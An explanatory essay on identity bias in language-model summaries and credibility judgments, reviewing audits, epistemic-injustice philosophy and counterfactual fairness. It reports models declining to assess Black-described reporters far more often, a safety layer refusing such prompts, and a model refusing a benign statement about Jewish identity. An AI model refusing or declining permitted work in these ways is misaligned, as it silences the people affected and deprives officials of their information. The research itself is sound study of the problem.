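Another of Kim and colleagues' checks could not show whether the occupation effect depended on the name. They report that the effect changed by 0 percent when they accounted for each name separately, and conclude that it did not depend on the name. But every name appeared equally often with both occupations, so the change would have been zero even if the gap had been far larger for some names than for others. In an exploratory analysis, they found that the occupation gap in similarity did vary by race.

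Gender made no detectable difference in the main analysis, but it affected reading level under one of the two alternative prompts, which limited summaries to 100 words. Race had statistically significant effects on sentiment and length, but these depended heavily on particular names and disappeared under both alternative prompts. Among the four Asian names, summaries for Thuy Kim, Minh Kim and Phuong Nguyen differed from the baseline more than average, while those for Hung Nguyen were close to average. Kim and colleagues suggest that the models responded to individual names rather than to race. "Washington", for example, might be associated with the city or the president.

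That explanation is plausible, but the study can't rule out a substantial race effect. Among men's names, similarity was 0.016 lower for Asian names than for white ones, a larger gap than between occupations. With only two names per group, the interval ran from −0.034 to +0.003. Kim and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit models with and without an effect, and these strongly favored no race effect. But their formula exaggerates the evidence against an effect because it treats all 46,528 summaries in the analysis as the sample, although race varied across only 16 names.

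The comparison of occupations has a similar weakness, which the intervals do not reflect. It used only one job title for each level of prestige. If models react to individual names, they may also react to individual job titles, and a study with one low-status job can't show whether they reacted to low status or to the words "street vendor". Testing twenty jobs at different levels of prestige could separate the two effects.

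### Whether a 1 percent difference matters

Kim and colleagues measured similarity by comparing the embedding of each summary with that of the original comment. An embedding is a list of numbers that software produces from a text, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. This comparison measures overlap in subject matter, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't directly test whether a summary is accurate. A summary that reversed a commenter's position could still score well.

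The summaries may also have scored lower because they repeated the job title, which could reduce similarity even if the rest of the summary were identical. One example from Gemini 3 Flash begins by introducing "Blanca Rodriguez, an Evangelical Christian and street vendor". "Street vendor" has little to do with pollution from power plants, while "financial analyst" is probably closer to the language of regulation.

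The same problem is clearer for reading level. Kim and colleagues used the Flesch–Kincaid formula, in which the grade rises by 11.8 for each additional syllable per word. "Street vendor" has three fewer syllables than "financial analyst", so using it instead once in a 100-word summary lowers the grade by 0.35. Doing so twice lowers it by 0.71, the whole reported difference. Deleting names and job titles from the summaries before scoring them would show how much of each effect remains. Copying may not explain everything, because Anthropic's models had the largest occupation gap even though adding an identity barely changed their average similarity scores.

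If the loss is real, its importance depends on how it is distributed. An average drop of 0.010 could mean that every street vendor's summary is worded slightly less exactly, which would hardly matter, or that a few summaries lose almost everything while most are unaffected. In the worst case that Kim and colleagues describe, similarity fell by 0.71. If that happened to one summary in 70 and the rest didn't change, the average would fall by about 0.010. An audit should therefore report how many comments lost an argument, as well as the average change.

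The worst case is weak evidence about occupation. The submission contained the text of an EPA notice about chemical risks. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized the notice when no name was attached, but when the commenter was Mary Miller, a street vendor, it gave only her name and job and "No further substantive feedback". The model may have left out the notice because it was the EPA's text and not her own feedback. The example compares her version with the anonymous one, so it doesn't show that a financial analyst would have fared better.

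Kim and colleagues suggest that small effects could accumulate over thousands of comments. But the average loss doesn't grow just because there are more comments. If 10,000 summaries each lose 1 percent of their content, officials still see 99 percent. The loss grows if software processes the same comment several times, for example by summarizing it, sorting it and then summarizing the group. It also matters more if it causes an official to miss an argument.

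The quality of the argument mattered far more than the commenter's occupation. Kim and colleagues rated each comment's writing from 1 to 5, and each additional point went with a similarity score about 0.094 higher, nine times the occupation gap. Deliberate spelling and grammar errors had almost no effect. The occupation gap seemed wider for less well-written comments, so a street vendor who also struggles to write might lose the most. This last result was exploratory and needs to be tested again.

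Kim and colleagues tested models that federal agencies could use in January 2026, the oldest of which, GPT-4, came out in 2023. The developers have since released newer models, and the same percentages may not apply to them. The study also excluded reasoning models such as GPT-5, which work through a problem before answering, because they don't allow the setting that minimizes randomness. A future audit could include them by running each version more times. Agencies may also add their own instructions and processing steps, and outside researchers have no access to tools such as the Justice Department's Docketscope. An agency could run the same audit on its own system at modest cost, but FedRAMP, the federal security certification for cloud services, doesn't require one.

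### Why other audits reach different results

A 2025 conference abstract, *When “Government-Approved” LLMs Silence Citizen Voices*, describes a similar audit with far more alarming results. Its design covers 10,000 federal comments and varies the commenter's age, gender, education, political affiliation and location. It reports from what it calls initial testing that gendered phrases such as "She urges" appeared only for women, some criticisms weakened and political affiliation changed the framing. It also reports that the models averaged below 0.5 on an index where 1 means that demographic details make no difference.

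Part of the disagreement with Kim and colleagues comes from what each study counts as bias. If a model has information that a commenter is a woman, writing "She urges" is accurate and doesn't weaken her argument, but a measure of how much the wording changes will still register a difference. Kim and colleagues compared each summary with the original comment, which shows whether the change made the summary less faithful. The weaker criticisms are more worrying, but the abstract doesn't report how often they occurred. It also describes an index below 0.5 as citizens being represented "at less than half of parity". That holds only if half a point on the index corresponds to half of a person's influence, which nobody has shown.

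The amount of information about the speaker also differs. A name and a job are weaker cues than a profile that includes someone's politics, and a model is presumably more likely to mention details that take up more of the prompt. Until the full results are available, Kim and colleagues' study is much better evidence of how large the effects are.

In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) studied summaries of more personal testimony. They used 154 interviews in which Black and white Americans described the main chapters of their lives. Three small open models summarized each interview five times and listed the person's core values. The interviews were confidential, so the researchers couldn't send them to large commercial models.

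One part of the study compared the groups' summaries without telling the models who was speaking. Qwen 2.5 7B's summaries were least similar in meaning to the interviews when the speakers were Black men. This comparison resembles the studies of omission more than an identity swap, because the groups told different stories in different ways.

In the other part, Subbiah and colleagues added a sentence stating the speaker's actual race and gender, then compared the summaries with ones made from the same interview without it. With the label added, all three models listed self-awareness or personal growth less often among Black men's values. One model listed hard work more often for white men and less often for white women. These comparisons isolate the effect of the label, but only for people it accurately describes. A full swap would also have labeled a Black man's interview as a white man's,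 to test whether the models left out personal growth only when the speaker was labeled a Black man. With 20 common values, four groups and three models, there are 240 comparisons, and chance alone would make about a dozen look significant at the 95 percent level. The finding about Black men is more convincing than the others because it appeared in every model.

Three psychology students also read eight of the interviews in full and rated the summaries. They found racial stereotypes only in summaries of Black people's interviews, and more gender stereotypes in summaries of men's interviews than of women's. One Black interviewee described growing up with few positive experiences of white people, and a model turned this into "hatred for white people". A similarity score could easily miss this kind of harm, because the summary kept the subject of the interviewee's account but changed what the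 person felt about it. Eight interviews are too few to estimate how common such errors are.

Subbiah and colleagues found gender differences and Kim and colleagues did not, perhaps partly because life stories leave a model more room for interpretation than comments on a regulation do. Kim and colleagues suggest that gender stereotypes have more influence when a model judges people than when it only preserves content. Consistent with this, Young and Matthews found that swapping the patient's gender and name changed 9.9 to 43.8 percent of urgency ratings, depending on the model.

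But the task can't be the whole explanation. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, swapped the gender in care records of 617 older people in London and had models summarize both versions. Llama 3 showed no gender differences on any measure. Google's Gemma used more direct language about men and more often played down women's needs. Kim and colleagues, who found no gender effect, tested Llama 3 but not Gemma.

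Young and Matthews also found that frequent changes need not favor one gender. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super changed its ratings most often, yet its changes disadvantaged men and women almost equally, with slightly more against men. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the woman the less urgent rating about twice as often as the man. Δ would detect DeepSeek's bias but come out near zero for Nemotron, where opposite changes cancel out. An auditor who reported only Δ would miss the fact that a patient's rating from Nemotron often depends on gender in one direction or the other. (Some changes may also be medically justified, since sex can affect the risk behind a symptom.)

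The choice of cue can change the result. When Young and Matthews changed only the stated gender and kept the name, DeepSeek still underrated women's urgency more often than men's, but the imbalance in Gemini 3 Flash disappeared. It returned when they changed the name as well. An audit that used only the words "man" and "woman" would have missed this bias in Gemini, which appears when a patient has both a gender and a name, as real patients do.

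## When a speaker's identity is relevant evidence

A speaker's identity is sometimes relevant to how credible her report is, and software that always ignored it would make avoidable mistakes. An identity-swap audit changes the speaker's identity and flags any resulting change in output as a possible fault, so it can flag changes that are justified. The approach makes sense when a surname affects how much weight a system gives a commenter's report about a well.

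Fricker's distinction between reliable and prejudicial stereotypes allows a speaker's identity to be relevant evidence. But Maitra points out that even a true stereotype can be prejudicial, because the person who holds it might have believed it whatever the evidence showed. An auditor therefore has to check whether the speaker's identity bears on the claim and whether the system responds to evidence about the individual.

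### A nurse and a banker on hospital staffing

Suppose a hospital plans to cut its night staff, and someone comments that two nurses often look after thirty patients at night. A system should give this report more weight if it comes from a nurse at the hospital than from a banker. The nurse has probably seen the rota, while the banker has probably heard about it from someone else. If nurses are right about such things 90 percent of the time and bankers 60 percent, the log-odds formula gives them weights of 2.20 and 0.41, so an audit would be wrong to require equal weights.

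The nurse has an advantage only on certain claims. The banker may know more about whether the hospital could borrow the money to hire staff, and neither job makes someone an authority on whether taxpayers should pay more for shorter waits. If a system favors the nurse on all three questions, it is reflecting a general esteem for nurses. The nurse also has an interest in having more colleagues. A system may take that into account as long as it does the same for a banker whose firm lends to the hospital.

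A writer's occupation matters less when the comment explains how the writer knows. If two versions of a comment differ only in the writer's stated job, and both include the sentence "I sat with my father for nine nights and counted", the job adds little evidence, and a large gap in how the system weighs them would be suspicious.

None of this justifies summarizing the banker's comment less faithfully. A summary has to report what people wrote, whether or not it is true, so the gap in faithfulness between summaries of street vendors' and financial analysts' comments would be a fault even if analysts knew more about the subject.

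### A group that is less accurate on average

A case is harder to judge when the group is a common target of prejudice. Suppose an agency asks a town's residents whether the river was already brown ten years ago. People who lived there at the time are right 80 percent of the time, and everyone else is guessing. Nine in ten native-born residents lived there then, but only six in ten immigrants did. Native-born residents are therefore right 77 percent of the time on average, and immigrants 68 percent.

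If a system has no other information about an immigrant, 68 percent is the best estimate of her reliability, but it is wrong for every individual. An immigrant who was there gets a weight of 0.75 when she should get 1.39, and a native-born resident who moved to the town last year gets 1.21 when he should get zero. Asking how long each person has lived in the town corrects both errors and makes their origin irrelevant. If the agency could easily have asked, it is unjust to discount the immigrant's report because of her group's average.

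A speaker's own record can also outweigh her group's average. Suppose the system gives each group's average the weight of ten answers, and a speaker has correctly answered 18 of 20 checkable questions about the town's past. The system's estimate of her accuracy becomes 83 percent if she is an immigrant and 86 percent if she is native-born, which narrows the gap from nine points to three. After 180 right answers out of 200, the gap is less than half a point. A gap that stayed near nine points despite such a record would show the resistance to evidence that marks a prejudicial stereotype, even though the original averages were correct.

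Philosophers disagree about what a hearer may do when no better evidence is available. On Fricker's account, the hearer may use the accurate average. McWilliams reports Sanford Goldberg's opposing argument that a hearer can respond properly to all her evidence and still wrong the speaker, if racism or sexism has distorted that evidence in ways she cannot detect. In *Replies to contributors*, Puddifoot (2025) adds that even a stereotype that reflects social reality can lead people to misjudge someone, depending on several factors besides its accuracy.

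The cause of the lower average may matter too. If immigrants know less about a proposed plant because the agency published its notices only in English, it may be accurate to give their factual claims less weight. They would still have a complaint, because the agency would be discounting their claims for ignorance it caused.

### Testimony about discrimination against one's own group

Suppose Amina Yusuf writes that a letting agent told her a flat was taken, then an hour later told a friend with an English surname that it was available. If a tester changes Amina's name to Emily Clark, the evidence changes too, because the story no longer describes discrimination against the writer's group.

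Yusuf may also know more about the subject than most people. Feminist philosophers such as Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding developed standpoint theory, which holds that people subject to an injustice are often in a better position to understand it. They encounter it more often, and they may need to understand the people who have power over them, while those people can manage without understanding them. McWilliams describes Elizabeth Anderson's related idea that people who deal mainly with one another come to share a view of the world. As a result, what disadvantaged people report may make no sense to members of an advantaged group.

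The objection that this argument licenses credibility excess succeeds against a rule that adds credibility for group membership alone. Such a rule could lead a system to treat Yusuf as an authority on every Muslim's experience, or to believe any accusation from a member of a disadvantaged group. A wealthy homeowner with the same surname may know nothing about renting. But standpoint theorists generally say that people gain the insight by reflecting on their experience, not automatically by belonging to a group. If experience makes Yusuf more reliable, Fricker's norm requires giving her more weight, so the extra weight is not an excess.

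How much more weight she should get depends on the claim. She is the best source on what the agent told her. She is also probably better than an inexperienced observer at recognizing a pretext, though she could still be wrong if the flat did come back on the market within the hour. Her experience is only a small sample of how often agents across the city turn away people with foreign surnames, so a systematic test would be better evidence of that.

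A system might instead discount her report because she has a personal stake. The agent has at least as strong a stake in denying it, so discounting only her report would be unjust.

### What counterfactual fairness requires

A well-known formal standard goes further than the swap audit. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed that a prediction about a person is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. In symbols, for every possible prediction y and every alternative group a′,

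P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a).

A is the protected attribute, such as race; X is everything else observed about the person; and Ŷ(A←a′) is the prediction after setting A to a′. Both sides refer to the same person, who actually belongs to group a.

Calculating the right-hand side requires a causal model and takes three steps. The analyst infers the person's unobserved background characteristics from the known facts about them, changes the protected attribute, and works out how everything that depends on it would have changed. A swap audit omits the last step. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) notes that ignoring these dependencies would make counterfactual fairness indistinguishable from individual fairness, which requires treating similar people similarly.

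A system can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose a system asks everyone how long they have lived in the town and ignores their origin. It passes a swap audit, because changing only the stated origin has no effect. But an immigrant might have lived there longer if she had been born in the country, so the system can fail the test of counterfactual fairness.

Kusner and colleagues accept such consequences. If race affects who defaults on loans, for example because prejudiced employers refuse to hire some people, their principle forbids basing lending decisions on even a perfect prediction of default. That may be attractive as a way to keep discrimination from harming the same people twice. It is much less attractive when the question is what color the river was, because the system would have to ignore who was there to see it.

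The opposite conflict follows from another of their examples. In it, aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of a certain race, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by color alone overcharges members of that race. In a simple linear model, also using race removes the unfairness, because the insurer can then separate the two reasons for choosing red.

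Phrases such as "I think" could work like red cars. If members of one group use them out of politeness and everyone else uses them to express doubt, a system has to consider the writer's group to judge how sure the writer is. It would rightly give more weight to a hedged report from the polite group than to the same words from someone else. A swap audit would flag this difference, even though the system could satisfy counterfactual fairness.

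The formula doesn't determine which attributes deserve protection, and Kusner and colleagues take that as given. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that someone must choose which imaginary worlds to compare with the real one. Other versions of the standard let an attribute affect the result along some paths but not others, which could make it acceptable to use a person's years in the town. But an essay in Phenomenal World (2019) describes these methods as keeping only the effects along paths "deemed" fair, so somebody still has to decide which paths those are.

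### Whether anyone can change only the identity

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020), Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann make a more basic objection, that no one can change a social identity and keep everything else the same. They discuss graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, when the university admitted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female ones. The gap vanished within departments, and it arose overall because women applied more often to the competitive ones. The usual causal diagram has an arrow from sex to choice of department, as if sex were a separate trait that produced the choice.

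Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the association of fields such as mathematics with men is part of what sex means as a social category. Similarly, they argue, if all Catholics replaced Sunday Mass with a Saturday service at a temple, it would be a mistake to assume that "Catholic" still had the same meaning and effects.

Even if an auditor changes only the identity that a hearer perceives, that change can alter what other facts mean. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), Kohler-Hausmann gives the example of a high school diploma. Segregation and neglect have left many Black neighborhoods with worse schools, so an employer may interpret the same diploma differently depending on the applicant's race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, describe a prosecutor who reads two files that show no earlier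 arrests. Because Black people face a higher risk of arrest, the prosecutor may find the clean record more surprising in the Black defendant's file, so matching the defendants' records can make them differ in another respect.

Kohler-Hausmann still considers audit studies valuable, though she doesn't think they isolate the effect of race. She thinks they provide evidence of discrimination because most people share the moral view that applicants who submit the same materials should get the same response.

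Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, defends audit studies, in which an experimenter changes the name on a job application and observes the response. She changes a signal of race to what it would probably have been if the applicant had belonged to the other group, which doesn't require changing anyone's race. Weinberger uses Kohler-Hausmann's example of an imaginary society in which Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the sidewalk for them. Dressing a commoner as a Royal will show whether pedestrians treat Royals differently, but it won't explain why Royals have a higher status.

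This defense suits language models well, because a tester can control all the text a model receives about a speaker. But it works only if the tester can list the signals that need changing. Weinberger describes a play based on a 2016 US presidential debate, in which a man played Hillary Clinton and a woman played Donald Trump, copying their words and gestures. Many in the audience reacted worse to the male Clinton than they had to the real Clinton, and some wondered why he smiled so much. This doesn't show that sexism played no part in the real debate, because people interpret a man's smile differently from a woman's. A tester who adjusted the smile would then have to consider the voice, posture and jokes.

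A short comment about well water is more like the job application, and a life story is more like the debate. Weinberger also agrees that deciding which effects of race count as discrimination requires a moral assumption. The objection therefore doesn't undermine an audit's finding that changing a name changed the output, but it does show that calling the change unjust requires a further argument.

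### Which differences an audit should flag

Strict invariance is still a good rule for summaries of the same comment, and for factual claims on which identity has no bearing. For other judgments of credibility, an auditor can investigate a difference in four steps:

1. Identify how the speaker's identity could affect their reliability on this claim, for example through training, being present or having a personal stake. If there is no plausible connection, flag the difference.
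2. Put the relevant fact in both versions, such as "I have lived here for twelve years" or "I am certain of this", and run them again. Flag any gap that the stated facts don't justify.
3. Add the same record of accurate answers on the topic to both versions. Flag a gap that doesn't shrink as the record grows.
4. Compare any remaining gap with the groups' accuracy on checkable claims, and flag excess weight as well as deficits.

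The nurse's advantage should pass if it shrinks when both speakers explain how they know. The immigrant's disadvantage should disappear at the second step. The hedged reports should get equal weight once both writers say they are certain. For Yusuf's letter, the tester has to change the story along with the name. She could write equally detailed accounts of discrimination against several groups, each told by a member of that group, and check whether the system believes some of them less. A gap would be weaker evidence of prejudice than one found by swapping only the name, because the accounts would differ in other ways too.

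The test depends most on a moral judgment when a group average is accurate and the system has no better evidence. Suppose one immigrant and one native-born resident disagree about the river, and nobody can find out how long either has lived there. If both answers were equally likely beforehand and the two err independently, a system that uses the averages will choose the native-born resident's answer and be right 61 percent of the time. If it ignores their origin, it can only pick at random and will be right half the time.

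An auditor who follows Fricker could accept the more accurate rule, as long as the system would change its estimate given new evidence. Another could flag the rule because it decides against the immigrant in every such dispute, even when she was there and the other speaker was not. The choice between these positions depends on how much accuracy is worth giving up to avoid that pattern, and on what the people involved could lose from a wrong answer.

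## Declining to assess a speaker

A system that is unsure how far to trust a speaker can leave her report out of the calculation. Arnold and colleagues found that some language models decline to assess a report much more often when the prompt describes the speaker as Black, and that common ways of auditing for bias would miss this. Leaving a report out may look like caution or even fairness, since the output contains nothing unfavorable about the speaker.

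### The two-urn game

The experiment adapts a game that psychologists have used since the 1960s to study how people revise their beliefs. The game uses two urns of colored chips. More than half the chips in the red urn are red, a share called p, and the same share of the chips in the blue urn is blue. A language model estimates the probability that the urn in play is the red one. Its prompt gives p, the starting probability of each urn, and the color of one chip from the urn in play. Then another participant, the reporter, draws a chip that the model can't see, announces its color, and expresses some doubt about how much the draw shows.

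Reporters tell the truth 80 percent of the time, but the prompt omits this. The model states its estimate of the reporter's reliability, q, explains it in two or three sentences, and combines everything into a final probability. Only the description of the reporter, such as "a Black male professor", changes between versions. The game is therefore an identity-swap audit in which anyone can calculate how much weight a report deserves.

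A reporter can announce red truthfully after drawing red, or falsely after drawing blue. If the urn is red, the probability of a red report is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). If the urn is blue, it is (1 − p)q + p(1 − q). The report should shift the log odds of the red urn by the logarithm of the ratio:

ℓ(q) = log { [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] / [(1 − p)q + p(1 − q)] }.

If 70 percent of the red urn's chips are red and both urns are equally likely at the start, a red report has these effects:

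| Reliability given to the reporter (q) | Shift in log odds | Probability of the red urn afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.85 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 0.49 | 62% |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0 | −0.85 | 30% |

When p is 1, so that each urn holds a single color, the formula reduces to log(q / (1 − q)), the weight in the best rule for combining reports. When q is 0.5, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal whatever p is, so even a hundred unanimous reports would have no effect on the model. A q of 0.6 is severe distrust, but many such reports still add up.

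Arnold and colleagues count a q of exactly 0.5 as declining to assess. This seems distinct from extreme distrust, which should also produce some values just above 0.5. At most 1.4 percent of sessions in any configuration fell between 0.5 and 0.6. The prompt had defined 0.5 as "no information", which might have suggested the number. When the researchers removed that definition, declines became rarer, but 11.7 percent of sessions still had a q of exactly 0.5 and none had a value just above it.

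### More trust, but fewer reports counted

Each session described the reporter in one of 22 ways. One description was "another participant", four mentioned irrelevant traits such as being left-handed, and nine used a single word for race, ethnicity or nationality. The other eight combined Black or white, male or female, and professor or elementary-school pupil. Arnold and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, four of them at both low and high reasoning effort. They ran 30 sessions in English for each description in each of the ten resulting configurations, or 6,600 sessions in total.

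OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at high effort showed the widest racial gap. These are its results for five descriptions of each race, with 150 sessions per race:

| | Black-described reporters | White-described reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions in which Luna declined | 46% | 9% |
| Average q when Luna assessed the reporter | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Reliability lost through declining | 0.162 | 0.027 |
| Average q over all sessions | 0.69 | 0.78 |

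The last row counts each decline as 0.5, which gives 0.54 × 0.85 + 0.46 × 0.5 = 0.69 for Black-described reporters and 0.91 × 0.81 + 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.78 for white-described reporters. The third row multiplies how often Luna declined by how much each decline lowered the reporter's figure. For a Black-described reporter, each decline lowered it by 0.35, from 0.85 to 0.5. These figures mean that, in an urn game with 70 percent urns, the average Black-described report moved Luna's conclusion about two thirds as far as the average white-described one.

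Audits often drop refusals and non-answers before they compare groups. An audit that did so here would find that Luna trusted Black-described reporters slightly more, and would report a small bias in their favor. Averaging over all sessions gets the direction right but understates the problem. Declining cost Black-described reporters 0.135 more than it cost white-described ones, and the extra trust in assessed sessions hides 0.04 of that. For male professors the two effects canceled. Luna declined the Black professor in 27 percent of sessions and the white professor in 10 percent, yet both averaged 0.77. (With 30 sessions each, that is eight declines against three, so it illustrates the arithmetic better than it establishes a fact about professors.)

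Luna's extra trust in Black-described reporters would be illusory if it had mainly declined to rate those it would otherwise have rated low. Arnold and colleagues tested this by making the least and most favorable assumptions about the missing ratings. The advantage stayed positive, between 0.010 and 0.092.

They call the loss invisibilization, after a Latin American term for leaving Afro-descendant and Indigenous people out of the categories a society uses to count its people. The loss was especially severe for children. In one comparison, the model declined to assess a Black elementary-school boy in 77 percent of sessions, a white one in 17 percent, and a reporter with no description in 13 percent.

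### Differences between models and between words

Not all language models behave like Luna. Claude Opus 5 never declined to assess a reporter in 1,320 sessions. At high effort, it gave reporters described as Black an average q of 0.91 and those described as white 0.86, overrating both. GPT-5.6 Terra either declined or trusted the reporter completely, and at low effort it declined more often for reporters described as white (47 percent versus 35 percent). Claude Sonnet 5 showed no statistically significant racial gap in how often it declined.

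In 54 percent of Claude Fable 5.1's sessions, a safety layer refused the prompt before the model produced an answer. This happened to 66 percent of reporters described as Black and 41 percent of those described as white. An agency using such a model would get no output for those comments, though a missing output is easier to notice than a q of 0.5.

Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to assess 76 percent of reporters described as Black and 73 percent of those described as white. An identity-swap audit would find almost nothing wrong with this, although the model ignored three quarters of the reports. Haiku did decline the Black participant more often when the description was only "a Black participant" or "a white participant". *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) points out that a model can get a perfect score on many bias benchmarks by being blind to race. A model that gave everybody a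 q of 0.5 would pass every swap test, but no report would affect its result. An auditor therefore also has to check that adding a report changes the result.

More reasoning usually made the problem worse. Raising reasoning effort widened Luna's racial gap in declining to assess speakers from 21 to 39 percentage points and increased Sonnet's overall rate of declining from 8 to 23 percent. Terra, however, declined slightly less often at high effort.

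The models' responses also depended on the particular word used. Among the single words for race or nationality, Luna at high effort declined most often for "Indigenous", at 67 percent, but its explanations mentioned identity in only 3 percent of those declines, compared with 65 percent for "Black". Arnold and colleagues then ran the four OpenAI configurations in Spanish, for another 2,760 sessions. The explanations mentioned identity in 70 percent of the declines for *afrodescendiente*, 37 percent for *indígena*, and none for *negro*, the direct translation of "Black".

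These percentages describe the reasons the models wrote for declining to assess a speaker, which are a poor guide to why they declined. Luna wrote that it would not adjust for a Black professor's race, gender or profession and that it had no independent information about his honesty, and it gave him 0.5. Opus wrote that it had no track record for a white participant and no reason to discount their word, and it gave them 0.9.

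Researchers have found similar reactions to words outside the urn game. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a small Llama model refused to respond to the sentence "Judaism is my heritage and my identity" on the ground that a reply might seem discriminatory. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, among religious groups, every model tested most often refused requests that named Jews or Muslims. When a system that combines testimony reacts this way to a speaker, it deprives her of influence and everyone else of her information.

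### Instructions and scoring

A developer who noticed the problem would probably try a new instruction first. Arnold and colleagues tried two. The first, tested with Luna at low effort, warned that the participant's reports "are not always accurate". A sensible response would be to trust every reporter a little less. When Luna did assess a reporter, its average q fell only from 0.83 to 0.77, but it declined to assess reporters far more often. The rate rose from 34 to 72 percent for Black-described reporters and from 13 to 37 percent for white-described ones.

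The second instruction was to treat the description as irrelevant and assess the reporter like any other participant. Given this instruction, the model stopped assessing most reporters, declining to assess between 63 and 93 percent of them in every group, including those with no description.

The researchers had more success when they changed the game. They ran it for twelve rounds with the same reporter and scored the model's stated reliability in each round:

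score = 1 − (q − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the report was true and 0 if it was false. This rule rewards honest estimates. With a reporter who is right 80 percent of the time, a q of 0.8 earns 0.84 per round on average, complete trust earns 0.80 and declining earns 0.75.

Scoring alone often led models to decline more reporters. When Luna was scored but never learned which reports were true, it declined 97 to 100 percent of reporters in the first round and kept q at 0.5 for all twelve rounds. Without scoring, its average q had been 0.81. The scoring rule itself may explain this. A q of 0.5 guarantees a score of 0.75, while a q of 0.8 scores only 0.36 when the report is false, so a model that cannot learn about the reporter has some reason to choose 0.5. Sonnet and Terra also declined most reporters under this rule, but Haiku declined fewer than before and Opus did not change.

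Luna's average q rose from 0.51 to 0.76 once the reporter's chip was revealed after each round, and it rose equally for Black-described and white-described reporters with the same record. The estimates followed Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of true reports and divides by the total number of reports plus two. The rule gives 0.5 before any evidence and 0.75 after eleven rounds in which 80 percent of reports were true.

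Arnold and colleagues report in their abstract that the racial gap in q fell below 0.02 by the last rounds in four of the five configurations they tested in full, but their results section reports a gap this small for all the models. Opus's gap initially ran in the opposite direction. Its trust estimate started higher for the Black-described reporter, at 0.90 against 0.82, and it reached equality by lowering both estimates as the record grew.

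A record of verified reports thus removed a bias that instructions had made worse. But Luna, Terra and Sonnet declined to assess 80 to 100 percent of reporters in the first round, when there was no record yet. A resident who comments on a single proposal would never reach a second round. The remedy suits people who report repeatedly on things that somebody later checks, such as volunteers who monitor a river.

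### Whether fairness training is the cause

Arnold and colleagues attribute the declines to alignment, the training that makes models follow their developers' rules, including rules against judging people by race. The models' frequent statements of impartiality support this, as does the effect of words such as "Black". Other findings fit less well. Describing the reporter as tall or left-handed also made models decline more often, though no fairness rule protects tall people. The models' most common explanation for declining was that the reporter had no track record. Since the study tested only finished models, it can't show at which stage of training they began to decline.

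Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, made the comparison that the urn study lacks, though for a different bias, by testing Llama 3 70B before and after alignment. When the model was asked outright whether "black" goes with ideas such as guilt and weapons, its answer was yes about half the time before alignment and 8 percent of the time afterwards. But when it had to match "black" and "white" with good and bad words, it paired "black" with the bad ones 64 percent of the time before alignment and 91 percent afterwards. The researchers inspected a smaller Llama model and found that the aligned version tended to treat the two words as colors, which probably left its safeguards inactive.

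So alignment can worsen a bias it is meant to reduce. But the mechanism seems nearly the opposite of Luna's, since Llama produced stereotypes when it failed to register race, and Luna seems to have dropped reports when it did register race. Running the urn game on one model before and after its fairness training would show more directly whether the training worsens the bias.

*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models treat all groups alike, even when they shouldn't, because it is harder to judge whether a difference between groups matters in a given case. The researchers had ten models, including Luna, decide whether the difference mattered before answering. In 28 of 40 combinations of model and benchmark, this was the best method they tried for recognizing cases that call for different treatment. The paper's account may explain why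 the models appeal to impartiality, but it can't explain Luna's racial gap. Equal treatment is the right policy in the urn game, and a model that followed it would give both reporters the same q.

### Injustice without hostility

Whatever the cause, Luna's treatment of Black-described reporters doesn't look like contempt, since it trusted them slightly more whenever it assessed them. Zanette, Hagi Hussein and Malloy (2023) found something similar in people. In *Adult's veracity judgments of Black and White children's statements*, they asked 593 Black and white Americans whether children who denied cheating on a test or damaging a laptop were lying or telling the truth. Both groups of adults tended to believe the Black children but not the white ones, and the tendency varied with how much they wanted to avoid prejudice. If the participants had been given an "unsure" option, some might have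 declined to judge, as Luna did.

The nearest idea in Fricker's work is pre-emptive testimonial injustice. *Imposed Silences and Shared Hermeneutical Responsibilities* (Medina 2013) explains that in such cases others exclude members of a group in advance by not asking them for information. Fricker's example in *Silence and Institutional Prejudice* is Duwayne Brooks, the main witness when a white gang murdered his friend Stephen Lawrence at a London bus stop in 1993. Both Brooks and Lawrence were Black. The only senior officer at the scene before the ambulance came did not try to find out from Brooks what had happened, and nobody suggested taking him on the search, although he knew where the attackers had last been. Luna does ask for the report, but when it declines to assess the speaker, the result is the same as if it had never asked.

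Prejudice explains how the police treated Brooks, but Luna does not show the usual marks of a prejudicial stereotype. Its ratings are not disparaging, and they change with evidence, since a verified record closed the gap. Luna is more like another of Fricker's examples from the same lecture, a height requirement that excludes members of shorter ethnic groups from a profession. Such a requirement discriminates even if nobody who applies it has a bad attitude.

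Perrine, in *Prejudice, Harming Knowers, and Testimonial Injustice*, argues that testimonial injustice doesn't require prejudice, just as a company can harm its neighbors by dumping chemicals without ill will. For Perrine, the injustice lies in interfering with someone's capacity to give knowledge. A hearer's disbelief doesn't interfere with that capacity, because the speaker has still communicated what she knows. So although dropping the prejudice requirement seems to bring Luna within the definition, on this view declining would become an injustice only through its effects, for example if people stopped commenting because they knew that software ignored them.

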